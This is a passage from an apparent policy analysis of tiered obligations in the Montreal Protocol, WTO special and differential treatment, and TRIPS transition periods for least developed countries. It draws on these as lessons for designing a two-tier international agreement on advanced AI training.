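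Emissions then dropped quickly. By 2019 the global total had returned to about its 2008–2012 level, and studies published in 2021 attributed a large part of the fall to eastern China. Finnish officials wrote in 2023 that, after the incident, other governments had persuaded China to change its laws, penalties and monitoring. Their remark is in emails between European governments published by the archive ToxicDocs (2023).

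The breach began after China's delay had expired, so a longer delay would not obviously have prevented it. Enforcement failed inside one country, and the discovery depended on scientists who happened to have instruments downwind. Monitoring coverage is still thin, and in 2025 the parties asked the Secretariat to keep assessing sites for new stations and gave it $100,000 for the work in 2026, according to the UN Environment Programme's *Decisions adopted by the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties* (2025).

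A similar mismatch has since appeared for HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that is a by-product of making a common refrigerant. Atmospheric measurements imply higher emissions than governments report. Argentina, India and Mexico reported generating the gas in 2024 without emitting any. The Environmental Investigation Agency found this surprising because some of the gas escapes even from well-run plants.

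### The delay ended but the category did not

The CFC delay ended automatically in 2010, and no developing country could extend it alone. But membership of the Article 5 group has no expiry date, and the parties have used the same group again for each new family of chemicals. A country that had used up its extra time on CFCs therefore received another delay for HCFCs and a third for HFCs.

The consumption test can't end a country's membership either, because it covers only CFCs and halons. Hardly anyone uses these now, so practically every country passes. Membership therefore depends on whether a country counts as developing. The parties listed the developing countries at their first meeting in 1989. In 1992 they decided not to adopt criteria for future classifications and to consider each country's application individually.

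The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VI/5*, from 1994, allows a country without complete data to hold Article 5 status only temporarily, normally for two years, and the country loses that status if it then fails to report. A country that gains Article 5 status late gets only what remains of the ten-year grace period, so it has the same end date as the others. The decision has no rule for a country that has become rich.

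Malta, Cyprus, Croatia, Romania and Slovenia left the developing-country group mainly at their own request, according to a Swedish official's email in the ToxicDocs collection. All five joined the European Union, which has its own strict rules on these chemicals, so they gave up less than most countries would. A government without such a reason to leave would lose time and access to money, and would have to contribute to the fund.

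In October 2023 the United States tested whether other parties could make a country leave the developing-country group, by proposing at the parties' meeting in Nairobi that they reclassify China as a developed country. According to UNEP's *Report of the Thirty-Fifth Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2023), the American delegate pointed out that China had become the second-largest economy and the largest producer and consumer of the controlled substances. He added that earlier meetings had changed countries' classification and that the 1992 decision called for case-by-case treatment.

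China's delegate replied that every earlier change had come from the country concerned, and that letting one state reclassify another would violate sovereignty. She added that developed countries had caused most of the damage to the ozone layer, and that China's emissions were far smaller, both in total and per person. Historical responsibility is a permanent reason for lighter duties, whereas low income is a reason only until a country grows richer. China makes similar claims about its status in trade talks.

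Russia, Brazil and Guinea-Bissau agreed that countries should nominate themselves, and the Gambia called the proposal "trivial politicking", according to the *Daily report for 23 October 2023* (2023) from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers UN environmental talks. According to UNEP's report, one delegate warned that other developing countries would be next. Several parties wanted at least to discuss it. The meeting adopted its agenda with the item in square brackets, pending informal talks. China was still an Article 5 country at the end of 2025.

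The European emails suggest why even sympathetic governments held back. Sweden thought China should no longer count as a developing country, but its officials noted full reclassification would bind China to the developed countries' limits from January 2025 with no transition. China would have had to go from a 67.5 per cent cut in HCFCs to a complete phase-out, and from a freeze on HFCs to a 40 per cent cut. German officials doubted the proposal could succeed and feared it would endanger the Kigali Amendment.

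Article 5 status gives a country a later timetable, access to the fund and an exemption from paying into it. The Polish and Finnish officials suggested separating these benefits, so that a richer country could lose access to the fund but keep its later timetable. Something similar already happens informally. According to a French official's email, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had agreed not to ask the fund for money while keeping their Article 5 status. This saves the fund money without either country having to admit to a change of status, but other states can't enforce it.

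In practice, a country leaves the tier only when it agrees to. The parties could decide the matter by majority vote, but they strongly prefer consensus. According to the Ozone Secretariat, a contested election for a committee seat in 2026 threatened to be the first time in the Protocol's history that they failed to reach it.

### Why the delay worked

The Montreal Protocol succeeded in large part because substitutes were available. Chemical companies found moderately priced replacements for most uses of CFCs, and the large producers could profit from selling them. Countries that switched ten years later could buy equipment that others had already tested. A delay is most useful when waiting makes the duty cheaper to meet. Costs have stayed low for HFCs. The Environmental Investigation Agency estimates that the fund's projects, if countries complete them, will avoid emissions for about $6 per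 tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. The treaty worked less well for CFC-11 in China, where some foam makers used the banned chemical because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

Trade restrictions gave states an economic reason to join the protocol. From 1990 the parties had to ban imports of CFCs from non-parties, and from 1993 they had to ban exports to them. They also had to list products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, and stop importing those from non-parties. A state that stayed out could still make its own CFCs, but it lost suppliers and customers each time another country joined. A state that joined but didn't accept a later amendment could still face restrictions, because it counts as a non-party for any substance whose limits it hasn't accepted. States that complied without joining could get an exemption.

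A two-tier AI agreement could similarly cut off supplies of computer chips, which also come from a few suppliers. The justification would be weaker, though, because the Montreal parties that cut off CFC supplies were giving up CFCs themselves, while the states withholding chips would still be doing what they punished others for.

The effect of the money is easier to see because the 1987 and 1990 deals offered the same ten-year delay. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the fund was created. The fund may not be the only reason they joined, since the London meeting also changed the voting rule and the scientific evidence had become more alarming. But the timing suggests that extra time alone was not enough to bring in the two countries whose participation mattered most.

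The fund could pay because a factory can show what it costs to replace a machine. Countries in the lower tier of the model AI agreement could not document their losses this way. If Kenya gives up training advanced systems, its main loss is whatever its companies and researchers might have built, and no committee could agree on that figure with much confidence. The Protocol also let poorer countries continue for fourteen years with something rich countries had stopped, whereas the model agreement would stop the poorer countries first. Under a Montreal-style grace period, the incumbents would halt their largest training runs and everyone else would follow later, which could be more dangerous than a late phase-out of refrigerants.

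## Self-declared status: special and differential treatment in the World Trade Organization

A country becomes a developing member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) by declaring itself one, whereas under the Montreal Protocol the other parties have to accept the claim before the country gets the later timetable. The WTO agreements don't define "developing country", and members "announce for themselves" whether they are developed or developing, according to the WTO's website. Least developed countries are the exception, because the WTO uses the United Nations list of them. In 2018, 89 of the 164 members called themselves developing, The Financial Express reported. Of these, Qatar had the highest income per person, at $75,660.

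Besides longer deadlines, the status lets a country ask for technical help with new rules. When a surge of imports hurts its producers, a developing member may keep emergency restrictions two years longer than a rich country can, according to Kelley Drye's *Developing Country Status Up for Debate at WTO*.

Developing countries may also subsidise farmers more. The rules allow the support that distorts trade most, such as guaranteed prices, up to 5 per cent of the value of production in developed countries and 10 per cent in developing ones, according to The Loop's *The unmaking of developing countries' special rights in global trade politics*. China accepted a limit of 8.5 per cent when it joined in 2001.

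Members also invoke the status in new negotiations to ask for lighter commitments than other members make. The status doesn't automatically bring lower tariffs abroad, because each importing country chooses which developing countries receive them.

Other members can challenge a country's use of a particular benefit, but without a definition of "developing country", a WTO panel (the body that first hears a dispute) would have little to test the country's claim against. Some regard self-declaration as an exercise of sovereignty that other states must respect, according to IELP Blog's *Could WTO Members Challenge In the Dispute Settlement Process the Self-Election Status* (2017). In Nairobi, China's delegate made much the same argument about the ozone treaty.

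### An expectation without a test

The legal basis is *Differential and More Favourable Treatment Reciprocity and Fuller Participation of Developing Countries* (1979), a decision under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which preceded the WTO. Trade lawyers call the decision the Enabling Clause. GATT's first article requires a country that cuts a tariff for one member to cut it for all, but the Enabling Clause allows exceptions in favour of developing countries. Under its fifth paragraph, rich countries also don't expect poorer ones to make concessions inconsistent with their development needs.

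In return, under paragraph 7, the poorer countries "expect to participate more fully in the framework of rights and obligations" as their economies develop. But the paragraph sets no income threshold or date and names no body to decide when a country has developed enough. Paragraph 9 provides for reviews of how the clause is working, not of which countries still need it. A country therefore keeps its status by default and decides for itself when to give it up, although it benefits from delaying.

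The Enabling Clause mostly permits better treatment without requiring it, since it says members "may" favour developing countries. Developing countries' firmer rights, such as the higher limit on farm support, come from the agreements that created the WTO in 1995. They accepted new obligations in those agreements, on patents for instance, and regard the easier terms as what they received in return.

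### The American criteria and the reply

In January 2019 the first Trump administration attacked self-declaration in a paper, *An Undifferentiated WTO*. It argued that all the rules applied to a few developed countries and only some of them to everybody else. China's income per person, adjusted for prices, had risen from $2,530 in 1995 to $14,354 in 2016, while sub-Saharan Africa's had started only slightly lower and reached just $3,387. Singapore's was $78,427, more than double the average in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries.

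A month later the United States proposed a decision to exclude some members from special treatment. As South Centre's *Systemic implications of US proposal* (2019) sets out, a country would lose access if it met any one of four criteria:

- it belonged to the OECD or had begun to join;
- it belonged to the G20;
- the World Bank classed it as high-income;
- it accounted for at least 0.5 per cent of world trade in goods.

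A revised draft, published by the WTO (2020), required three consecutive years in the high-income class, so one year of high oil prices would not be enough to exclude a country. The exclusion covered current and future negotiations and the resulting agreements, but did not affect rights under older agreements. South Centre (2019) calculated that the criteria would have excluded 34 developing members. Negotiators on a particular subject could still agree to exclude more developing countries.

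Ten developing countries, including China, India, South Africa, Kenya and Pakistan, replied in a joint paper that the American figures ignored how far behind developing countries still were in income per person and in their capacity to negotiate and carry out rules. A passage reproduced by Third World Network, an advocacy group critical of rich countries' trade policy, defends the division into developed and developing countries on the basis of structural differences between their economies.

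In December 2019, India's *Procedures to strengthen the negotiating function of the WTO* called special treatment an entitlement "for which we have paid". It also called the criteria arbitrary and said many were unrelated to development.

India was right about the G20. Countries join that group by invitation, partly because their economies are large, and a country with a large economy can still be poor. By the American paper's figures, India's income per person in 2016 was less than half of China's, yet the G20 criterion alone would have excluded India from special treatment. A country could not leave this category by becoming poorer or avoid it through its own policies.

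The income figures can support either side. China's income per person had grown more than fivefold, but it was still about two fifths of South Korea's. Dennis Shea, the American ambassador, observed in *Statement As Delivered by Ambassador Dennis Shea* (2020) that China no longer claimed to be in the same position as Benin or Liberia, so he asked whether it thought it was in the same position as Kenya or Pakistan. China's income per person was by then nearly four times Kenya's and more than three times Pakistan's.

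Much of the disagreement comes from using one label for two purposes. Low income per person and limited administrative capacity are good reasons to give a country more time to comply, but they are much less useful for judging whether other countries can tolerate its subsidies. If Malawi subsidises cotton, farmers in Mali will barely notice, but Chinese or American subsidies can move the world price. It therefore makes sense to use a size criterion for subsidies and an income or capacity criterion for deadlines. Under the American draft, a country that met any one of four criteria would have lost both kinds of relief.

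### Giving up the benefits and keeping the name

Members reached no consensus on the criteria, but several made their own concessions. In a joint statement in March 2019, President Bolsonaro of Brazil agreed to begin forgoing special treatment in WTO negotiations, and President Trump supported Brazil's application to join the OECD. That July, Trump gave his trade representative 90 days to secure changes at the WTO. After that, the United States would no longer treat a country as developing if it considered the country's claim to that status unjustified.

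Singapore announced in September that it would not seek special treatment in current or future negotiations. South Korea followed on 25 October, the day after Trump's deadline. It gave up special treatment in future negotiations but not its developing-country status, which it had used mainly to protect its farmers, according to Drishti IAS's *Developing Country Status in WTO* (2019). It could therefore keep its rice tariff of more than 500 per cent until a new agreement changed it. Costa Rica made a similar promise in 2020, while joining the OECD.

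On 23 September 2025, Premier Li Qiang said that China "will not seek new special and differential treatment in current and future" WTO negotiations. A Chinese envoy explained the next day that the pledge did not affect China's rights under existing agreements or its status as a developing country, in the WTO or anywhere else, according to Xinhua's *China's decision not to seek new special treatment at WTO* (2025).

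*China waives S&DT rights in WTO talks, reaffirms developing status* (Kanth, 2025) reports that China's accompanying position paper also protects solutions already agreed with other members in current negotiations. In the paper, China says the decision sets no precedent for other treaties, so its place in the ozone treaty's developing-country group is unaffected. China keeps its 8.5 per cent limit on farm support but has promised not to ask for an easier limit if members negotiate a new one.

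On paper, this is most of what the 2019 draft demanded of China, since that draft also left older agreements unchanged. But China chose the terms itself and accepted no criterion that would apply to India or Indonesia. Its envoy said China would keep defending other developing countries' right to ask for special treatment.

The WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, called the pledge "a pivotal moment", and Britain welcomed it while encouraging further steps. The United States reportedly criticised it at a meeting that October. Negotiators told Kanth anonymously that the pledge might not matter much, because the WTO had few negotiations under way. Lenk, in *China renounces special and differential treatment as a developing country*, thought that China had lost a tactical advantage. He added that experts disagree about how far special treatment changed the outcome of earlier negotiations.

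### Yaoundé and after

The pledge did not settle the wider dispute. Ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026. According to the Graduate Institute's *14th WTO Ministerial Conference*, the United States blamed self-declaration for the WTO's dysfunction, and China warned that criteria imposed from outside would marginalise the most vulnerable members. The conference closed without an overall declaration, as the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026) reported.

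Ministers did adopt a decision to make existing special treatment work better in the agreements on food safety and product standards. They sent a draft declaration on reform back to Geneva, where the chair hoped members would adopt it in May, according to *MC14 Reactions* (2026). Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* noted that even this draft left any substantive recommendations to the next ministerial conference.

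The two sides were no closer to agreement in July. A group led by the United States and the European Union wanted special treatment to be time-bound, targeted and based on evidence of need, and most developing countries opposed this, according to Kanth's *Sharp divisions emerge at WTO over future of S&DT* (2026). In October the official in charge of the development talks was still holding small meetings to identify themes for discussion, the WTO (2026) reported. According to Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026), the negotiators seemed to be waiting for politics to allow real progress. The next ministerial conference is due in 2028.

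Narrower talks have gone better. On 26 November members discussed developing countries' requests for simpler procedures when they restrict imports in a balance-of-payments crisis, and for more flexible customs rules for the poorest members. Many welcomed the practical approach, according to the WTO's *Members consider pragmatic approaches to talks on special and differential treatment* (2026). Governments evidently find it easier to discuss what help a country needs with a particular rule than which countries deserve help in general.

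### An exemption that ends at $1,000

Two WTO agreements already work on that narrower basis. One of them, the subsidies agreement, prohibits export subsidies, which are payments or tax breaks that a company gets only if it exports. Article 27 gave most developing countries eight years before the ban applied. Annex VII gives a longer exemption to the least developed countries and to a list of named countries that includes India, Kenya and Pakistan. A named country loses its exemption when its income per person reaches $1,000 a year.

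The original text didn't specify how to adjust that figure for inflation. In 2001 ministers settled on 1990 dollars and decided that a country would lose the exemption only after three consecutive years above the threshold. If its income falls below $1,000 again, it regains the exemption. The WTO's staff do the calculation, so neither the country nor its competitors have to agree that it has developed.

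In 2017 the staff calculated that India had been above the threshold in 2013, 2014 and 2015. In 2018 the United States brought a case against Indian export schemes that it valued at more than $7 billion a year. India didn't deny passing the threshold, but argued that it had now joined the other developing countries and was entitled to the same eight years to adjust, starting from its own graduation.

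The panel rejected this in October 2019. It counted the eight years from the WTO's creation in January 1995, so they had expired for everyone at the start of 2003. India therefore went from a full exemption to a full ban without a transition. The panel found most of the challenged subsidies illegal and gave India 90 to 180 days to withdraw them, depending on the scheme.

India appealed in November. Three weeks later the WTO's Appellate Body could no longer hear new cases, because the United States had blocked new appointments and too few judges remained. The panel's ruling never became binding, and the two governments settled the case along with several other disputes in 2023. By then India had replaced one of its largest schemes.

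The criterion identified a graduate without a political argument, but enforcement failed. The United States insisted on India's graduation while disabling the court that could have made it final. The lack of a transition was also a design fault, because it gives a government close to the threshold good reason to contest the calculation or delay the case.

The same article withdraws the exemption more gradually from successful industries. When a developing country supplies at least 3.25 per cent of world trade in a product for two consecutive years, it must phase out export subsidies for that product. Most developing countries get two years to do so, and those in Annex VII get eight. A poor country with a large textile industry can lose its exemption for textiles and keep it for everything else. This product-level rule addresses the harm to competitors much more precisely than a test based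 on G20 membership does.

### Customs duties that wait for help

The Trade Facilitation Agreement, in force since 2017, requires members to simplify their customs procedures. Each developing country sorts the agreement's provisions into three categories. It carries out those in Category A when the agreement takes effect, or a year later if it is a least developed country. It sets later dates for those in Categories B and C, and for Category C it must first acquire the capacity to comply, with outside assistance.

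For example, a country might publish its import forms at once, introduce electronic payment in three years, and promise a single online system for all its border agencies once a donor has helped build it. If the help doesn't arrive, the country can ask for more time. The first extension is automatic if it is no longer than eighteen months, or three years for a least developed country. After that, if the country still considers itself unable to comply and gets no further extension, a group of experts examines its capacity. A developing country doesn't have to carry out a Category C provision until it has the capacity.

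Developing countries still self-declare under the Trade Facilitation Agreement (TFA), but they do so one provision at a time. The TFA Database's *Developing Members* lists 90 members, including Israel, Hong Kong and Brunei, and nobody had to argue over whether they belonged. China put 94 per cent of the provisions in Category A, four in Category B and none in Category C, and it met the later deadlines well ahead of schedule, according to its position paper. A country that exaggerated its needs would have to do so publicly for each provision.

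Countries also have less reason to exaggerate their needs, since faster customs clearance helps their own exporters and a government that delays the reform bears much of the loss itself. The design would work less well for policies such as export subsidies, where a government that delays reform passes some of the losses to foreign competitors. The agreement's promise of aid is also weak, because donors agree to facilitate assistance but the text sets no amount.

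### What self-declaration costs and what it protects

Any member can claim developing-country status, so a claim carries little information. A negotiator who offers a concession to "developing countries" has to assume that Qatar and China may take it as well as Kenya, and will probably offer less. The United States argued that this hurts the countries in greatest need most. That is plausible, but Lenk doubts that special treatment ever changed much, so they may lose more goodwill than trade.

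The distrust has led the United States to act unilaterally. In February 2020 it revised its own list of countries that get lenient treatment when it investigates foreign subsidies, removing Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa, among others. It used criteria similar to those that the WTO had not adopted. Self-declared status did not protect these countries from a large importer that applied its own definition of a developing country.

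Inside the WTO, self-declaration does protect developing countries. Members decide by consensus, so no group can impose criteria on the others. The American draft shows what criteria a powerful member might choose if it could. Self-declaration also has the political benefit of keeping developing countries in one group. Ravi (2026), in *India's WTO moment is now*, warned that a separate category for emerging economies would weaken their solidarity, and suggested that India voluntarily give up some flexibilities instead. But the consensus rule also lets a country that has become rich keep its developing-country status for as long as it likes, and whether it gives up that status voluntarily depends on whether it wants something in return, such as OECD membership or better relations with Washington.

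In a tiered AI agreement, the customs model could suit duties such as opening data centres to inspection. A country without trained inspectors could commit to comply by a set date, or delay the duty until it receives training that the upper tier has promised to fund. Self-declaration would not work for deciding who may train the most advanced systems, because any state that wanted to train them would declare itself qualified.

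## A transition that keeps being extended: patent rules for the least developed countries

The customs agreement lets a poor country delay a duty until outside help arrives. An earlier WTO agreement also gave poor countries more time to meet its patent rules, but with fixed deadlines and a much vaguer promise of help. The Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS), concluded in 1994 along with the treaty that created the WTO, requires every member to protect patents, copyright and trademarks to a common minimum standard. For example, patents must last at least twenty years, and a country may not exclude medicines as a class. GATT had mainly cut tariffs, which changes little inside a country. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, points out that TRIPS called for new laws, border controls and enforcement procedures.

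Developing countries resisted at first. *After the second extension of the transition period for LDCs* (Hold and Mercurio, 2013) describes how rich countries got them to agree by offering better access to their farm and textile markets and by threatening trade sanctions. The LDCs played little part in the talks but made three requests in 1989, according to *Least-developed countries, transfer of technology and the TRIPS Agreement* (Watal and Caminero, 2018). They asked to be exempt from the new duties for as long as they remained LDCs, to get help preparing for those duties, and to receive technology.

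The LDCs got most of this. Article 66.1 gave them a ten-year exemption instead of an open-ended one, citing their lack of money and administrators and their need to build "a viable technological base". Article 66.2 says that developed countries "shall provide incentives" to their own companies and institutions to encourage technology transfer to LDCs, to help them build that base. Article 67 adds technical and financial assistance, on request and on mutually agreed terms. The LDCs were thus supposed to use the time and technology to develop industries that could benefit from patents, and then to start protecting patents.

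| Who, and which duties | Original deadline | Later deadlines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developed countries, all duties | January 1996 | none |
| Developing countries, most duties | January 2000 | none |
| Developing countries, product patents in fields they had not covered before | January 2005 | none |
| LDCs, most duties | January 2006 | July 2013, July 2021, July 2034 |
| LDCs, patents and undisclosed data for medicines | January 2006 | January 2016, January 2033 |

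The rules against discrimination, in Articles 3 to 5, have applied to all members since 1996. An LDC can go without a patent law, but if it has one, it must generally treat foreign inventors as well as it treats its own.

### The "duly motivated request"

If the current end date doesn't change, the LDCs' original ten-year transition will have lasted thirty-eight and a half years. LDCs can keep asking for extensions because Article 66.1 requires the TRIPS Council, on which all WTO members sit, to extend the period "upon duly motivated request" by an LDC. The country has to give reasons, but the article doesn't specify which reasons are sufficient or what evidence the country must supply. In *Need for Extension of the LDC Transition Period Under Article 66.1*, Syam (2021) argues that the word "shall" leaves the Council no right to refuse or to add conditions. In practice, as he acknowledges,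 members have negotiated the terms every time.

| Year of decision | What the LDCs asked for | What they got |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2005 | 15 years | 7½ years |
| 2013 | as long as a country remains an LDC | 8 years |
| 2015 (medicines only) | an indefinite exemption | 17 years |
| 2021 | as long as a country remains an LDC, plus 12 years | 13 years |

Hold and Mercurio found no reasoning behind the length of the 2005 extension. The LDCs wanted fifteen years, rich countries offered five, and a ministerial conference was approaching. Some rich countries preferred to judge each LDC separately, which would at least have shown which ones were close to ready. The Maldives got its own two-year extension that year, but the other LDCs received a common date.

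Chad submitted the 2020 request on the LDCs' behalf, arguing that the pandemic had set back their development and that a country's difficulties don't disappear when it leaves the LDC list. Syam adds that the criteria for leaving the list don't measure technology, so a country could lose the exemption without having built the technological base that the exemption was meant to help it develop.

The least developed countries (LDCs) received a longer extension than before, but it does not cover the years after graduation. The WTO TRIPS Council's *Extension of the Transition Period Under Article 66.1* (2021) ends the exemption on 1 July 2034 or when a country stops being an LDC, whichever comes first. LDCs may still request further extensions. Kanth (2021), in *LDCs obtain 13 year TRIPS transition period, but nothing on post-graduation*, cites unnamed sources who said that large developed countries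 and the WTO director-general's office had pressed the LDCs to drop their request for twelve more years after graduation. The South Centre (2021) regretted the outcome and complained that discussion of the text had begun late, although the request was nearly nine months old.

Members have therefore tightened one term of the exemption and loosened another. Under the 2002 and 2005 extensions, a country that left the LDC list kept the exemption until the expiry date shared by all LDCs. Since 2013, a country has lost the exemption as soon as it leaves the list.

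### May a country weaken the protection it already has?

Many LDCs already had some patent law, so members also had to decide whether a country could repeal it during the wait. Article 65 forbids developing countries to move further from the TRIPS standard during their transition. Article 66.1 has no such clause for LDCs, but the 2005 decision added one. An LDC that already granted patents on medicines, say, would have been unable to remove them under that clause, although a neighbour without a patent law had no duty to introduce one. (The separate extension for medicines limited the effect in that particular field.)

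Rwanda and several campaign groups objected that the clause took away freedom the treaty had given. In 2013 the United States argued for preserving what LDCs had already achieved. In the compromise, LDCs accepted a fixed eight years instead of an open-ended exemption, and rich countries gave up the binding clause. LDCs now only "express their determination" to preserve and continue their progress, and the 2021 decision repeats those words. A government that weakens its patent law can therefore argue that it has broken no rule, though it may still face diplomatic pressure.

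### Why India's deadline held

From the early 1970s, Indian law granted patents on ways of making a medicine but not on the medicine itself. A company that found another way to make a drug could legally sell a copy, and India developed a large industry making such copies. TRIPS allowed India to keep this rule until 1 January 2005, but India had to accept applications for product patents and hold them unexamined in a "mailbox" until then.

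India neither received nor legally needed an extension. Its government issued an ordinance introducing product patents days before the deadline, and parliament replaced it with a permanent law a few months later. The law gave narrower protection than many drug companies wanted. It bars patents on new forms of a known drug unless they work better, and it let companies that were already selling copies of drugs with mailbox applications continue in return for a reasonable royalty. In 2013 Hold and Mercurio reported that several thousand mailbox applications were still pending and would probably fail.

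One reason is that Article 65 has no extension clause, so India would have needed a waiver, which other members could have refused. The LDCs could rely on a provision that requires the Council to grant extensions.

Foreign companies also had much more to lose in India. The United States withdrew tariff preferences from Indian pharmaceutical products in 1992, before TRIPS existed. When India failed to give the mailbox a proper legal basis, the United States took the country to the WTO and won in 1997, and India changed its law in 1999. Thousands of applicants had filed through the mailbox and had a direct interest in the 2005 date. By contrast, Hold and Mercurio thought that nobody would sue an LDC, because its market was too small to justify a case and the complaint would be a public relations disaster.

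India could also comply without much help, so its deadline didn't depend on anyone else's promise. It had a patent office, experienced courts and drug companies that could survive the change.

These differences all would have pushed the outcome in the same direction, so comparing India with the LDCs can't show how much each one mattered. The extension clause probably wasn't decisive, though. It mainly made it legal for LDCs to do what they would have done anyway. If their exemption had lapsed in 2013, most of them would have been in breach, but according to Hold and Mercurio, nothing would have happened to them. Hold and Mercurio even suggested a moratorium on disputes as a more honest solution, since it would have admitted the breach.

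### Did the technology arrive?

At first, hardly anyone checked whether rich countries were carrying out the duty. Bangladesh mentioned it in passing at a Council meeting in 1997, and Haiti asked in December 1998 how it was being carried out. Because the same meeting took up the mailbox, Watal and Caminero suspect that the subject reached the agenda only as part of a bargain. In 2001 Zambia warned that LDCs without a technological base might be unable to apply TRIPS in 2006 and would then need more time. Two years later members agreed that developed countries should report annually on what they were doing to meet the duty.

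Moon (2008), in *Does TRIPS Art. 66.2 Encourage Technology Transfer to LDCs?*, read all 830 pages of the reports submitted from 1999 to 2007, which described 292 separate programmes. Only 90 programmes (31 per cent) specifically targeted LDCs that belonged to the WTO, and only 64 (22 per cent) also transferred technology. The 22 per cent rises to 29 per cent if LDCs outside the WTO are included.

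She used New Zealand's definition of technology transfer, the broadest available, which covers equipment, designs, skills, and links between producers. She also counted scholarships in technical fields, support for schools, and training in intellectual property law. But most programmes still failed one test or the other. Spain reported a database of Spanish-language patents for Latin America, where no Spanish-speaking country is an LDC. Australia listed about $300 million of governance aid without saying how much of it, if any, involved technology. Ireland said it was not involved in technology transfer, but argued that its aid for basic needs helped countries benefit from technology transfer by others.

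Moon's figures are shares of programmes and don't measure how much technology moved. One large vaccine factory could matter more than fifty training courses. Regional programmes that she excluded may also have helped some LDCs. But governments wrote the reports themselves and had good reason to count programmes generously, and a stricter definition would have produced a lower share. Only Sweden claimed that Article 66.2 had led it to create a particular programme. The other programmes may have been ordinary aid that would have existed without TRIPS. Her later review, *Meaningful Technology Transfer to LDCs* (Moon 2011), again found little evidence of significant incentives beyond business as usual.

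Watal and Caminero, who worked at the WTO, examined the reports from 2003 to 2016. The Council received 239 of the 490 reports it would have received if every developed country, including each member of the European Union, had reported every year. Most of the missing reports were separate ones from EU members, whose duty the EU's own report may already cover. A government can also encourage technology transfer without reporting it. The number of LDC WTO members listed as beneficiaries rose from 27 in 2003 to 35 in 2016.

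They did not calculate a share comparable to Moon's, and they used each government's own definition of transfer because WTO members have never agreed on one. Japan, for instance, counts support for stronger intellectual property protection, on the grounds that companies are more willing to bring technology to countries that protect it. On this view, teaching an LDC's officials to administer patents counts as part of what the LDC gets in return for agreeing to have patents. The programmes in their survey also include satellite images of landslides in Nepal and support for elections in Zambia, which may be excellent projects but have little to do with building an industrial base.

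A later WTO staff paper, *Reflection on the implementation of Decision on Implementation of Article 66.2* (van Weelde, Wu and colleagues, 2023), sorts 708 programmes from 2018 to 2020 into seven categories of technology, including "business, trade and finance" and "education and social sciences". That is more than twice as many programmes as Moon found in nine years, but a count with such wide categories can't show whether more technology reached the LDCs. The LDCs' own priorities were narrower: agriculture, climate and environment, health, and information technology. In a survey that the WTO (2023) describes, 18 LDCs answered questions about their needs, and the most widely valued incentive was government-funded joint research.

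The LDC Group (2018) complained that implementation "continues to fall short of the letter and spirit" of the duty. Yet Watal and Caminero note that no LDC had given the Council an assessment of whether the reported programmes worked. Small delegations that cover the whole WTO struggle to read hundreds of pages of reports, let alone inspect projects at home. Article 71.1 also requires a wider periodic review of how members have implemented TRIPS, but according to *Towards a Development Oriented TRIPS Review Under Article 71.1* (2026), that review has never taken place.

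The exemption may have brought in more technology than the promise did. Watal and Caminero mention that an Indian company began making newer HIV drugs in Uganda after India introduced drug patents. Uganda still had no duty to protect drug patents, so it had become an attractive place to make copies. Bangladesh also used the exemption to build up its drug industry, according to UNCTAD.

### Can a government promise what its companies own?

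Developed countries reply that companies own most of the technology. Patents are private rights, so it may be difficult to compel a government to transfer what it doesn't control, as JURIST's *Article 66.2 of TRIPS Agreement* (2021) explains. The EU likewise told the Council in 2003 that the private sector holds most technology. It had also refused a request for the terms of licensing deals, partly because companies treat them as confidential.

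Companies may also have good commercial reasons to stay away. IP-Watch's *Panel Policy Answers Needed to Boost Technology Transfer to LDCs* (2008) reports a discussion at which the economist Dominique Foray described a virtuous circle in which countries able to absorb new technology attract investment, which makes them better at absorbing it. The poorest countries tend to be outside that circle. Malawi can't demand technology in return for access to its market the way China has.

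This defence is weaker because Article 66.2 requires governments to provide incentives, which they control, rather than to deliver technology. A government can subsidise a company that trains engineers in Zambia, insure its investment there or pay for a licence. Australia said at an early Council meeting that money for enterprises was possibly one of the most effective ways to meet the article's aims. The duty is weak mainly because the article doesn't specify how large the incentives must be or what they must achieve. A government that pays for a few scholarships can plausibly claim to comply, and an LDC bringing a case would struggle to show what the breach was.

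### When the promised capacity does not come

Members once tried to link the deadline to assistance. In 2005 they asked each LDC to list, preferably by January 2008, what it needed to comply. By mid-2013 only eight of the 34 LDC members had done so, and those eight had received little response. Bangladesh asked for about $71 million, including $14.5 million for community museums and research on traditional knowledge, but some donors thought the money should only fund compliance with TRIPS. Donors said they would pay if LDCs treated the reform as a priority, while LDCs said they could have carried it out with donor funding. The Montreal Protocol's fund had a committee to settle such arguments, but TRIPS has no equivalent. The 2013 decision dropped the lists.

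LDCs had argued that they needed more time because they lacked capacity. They still lacked it in 2013 and 2021, so they could make the same argument again, and nobody could decently reject it. They will probably be able to make it in 2034 too. Hold and Mercurio thought that most LDCs already assumed they would never have to comply.

Lack of capacity is only part of the explanation. Patents do little for innovation in a country with few laboratories, and they can make medicines more expensive, so an LDC with a good patent office might still prefer to wait. The LDCs' repeated requests for an exemption tied to their status suggest that many do. Better-funded help would have removed their best argument for an extension, but they would still have wanted one.

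Rich countries' broken promises under TRIPS hurt their own companies as well as the LDCs. They provided too little help, so the LDCs missed out on technology but kept their exemption, and the companies went without patent protection in some small markets. Suppose the model AI agreement let Kenya train advanced systems once it had secure data centres and qualified inspectors, and made the upper tier responsible for helping it get them. The incumbents would have less reason to keep their promise than rich countries had under TRIPS, because they would gain if Kenya remained barred.

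Lifting Kenya's restriction on a fixed date would remove that gain, but it could also allow dangerous training in unsecured data centres. It would be safer to penalise the upper tier for failing to deliver the promised help, for instance by reducing the amount of training it may license until the help arrives. The agreement would then have to define the help in units that an outsider can count, such as hours of computing time or trained inspectors, and require it in addition to existing aid. Upper-tier governments would also find it harder to use private ownership of the technology as an excuse, because companies would need a government licence to train their largest models, and the licence could require them to share access.

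## Lists of named countries: differentiated responsibilities in the climate treaties

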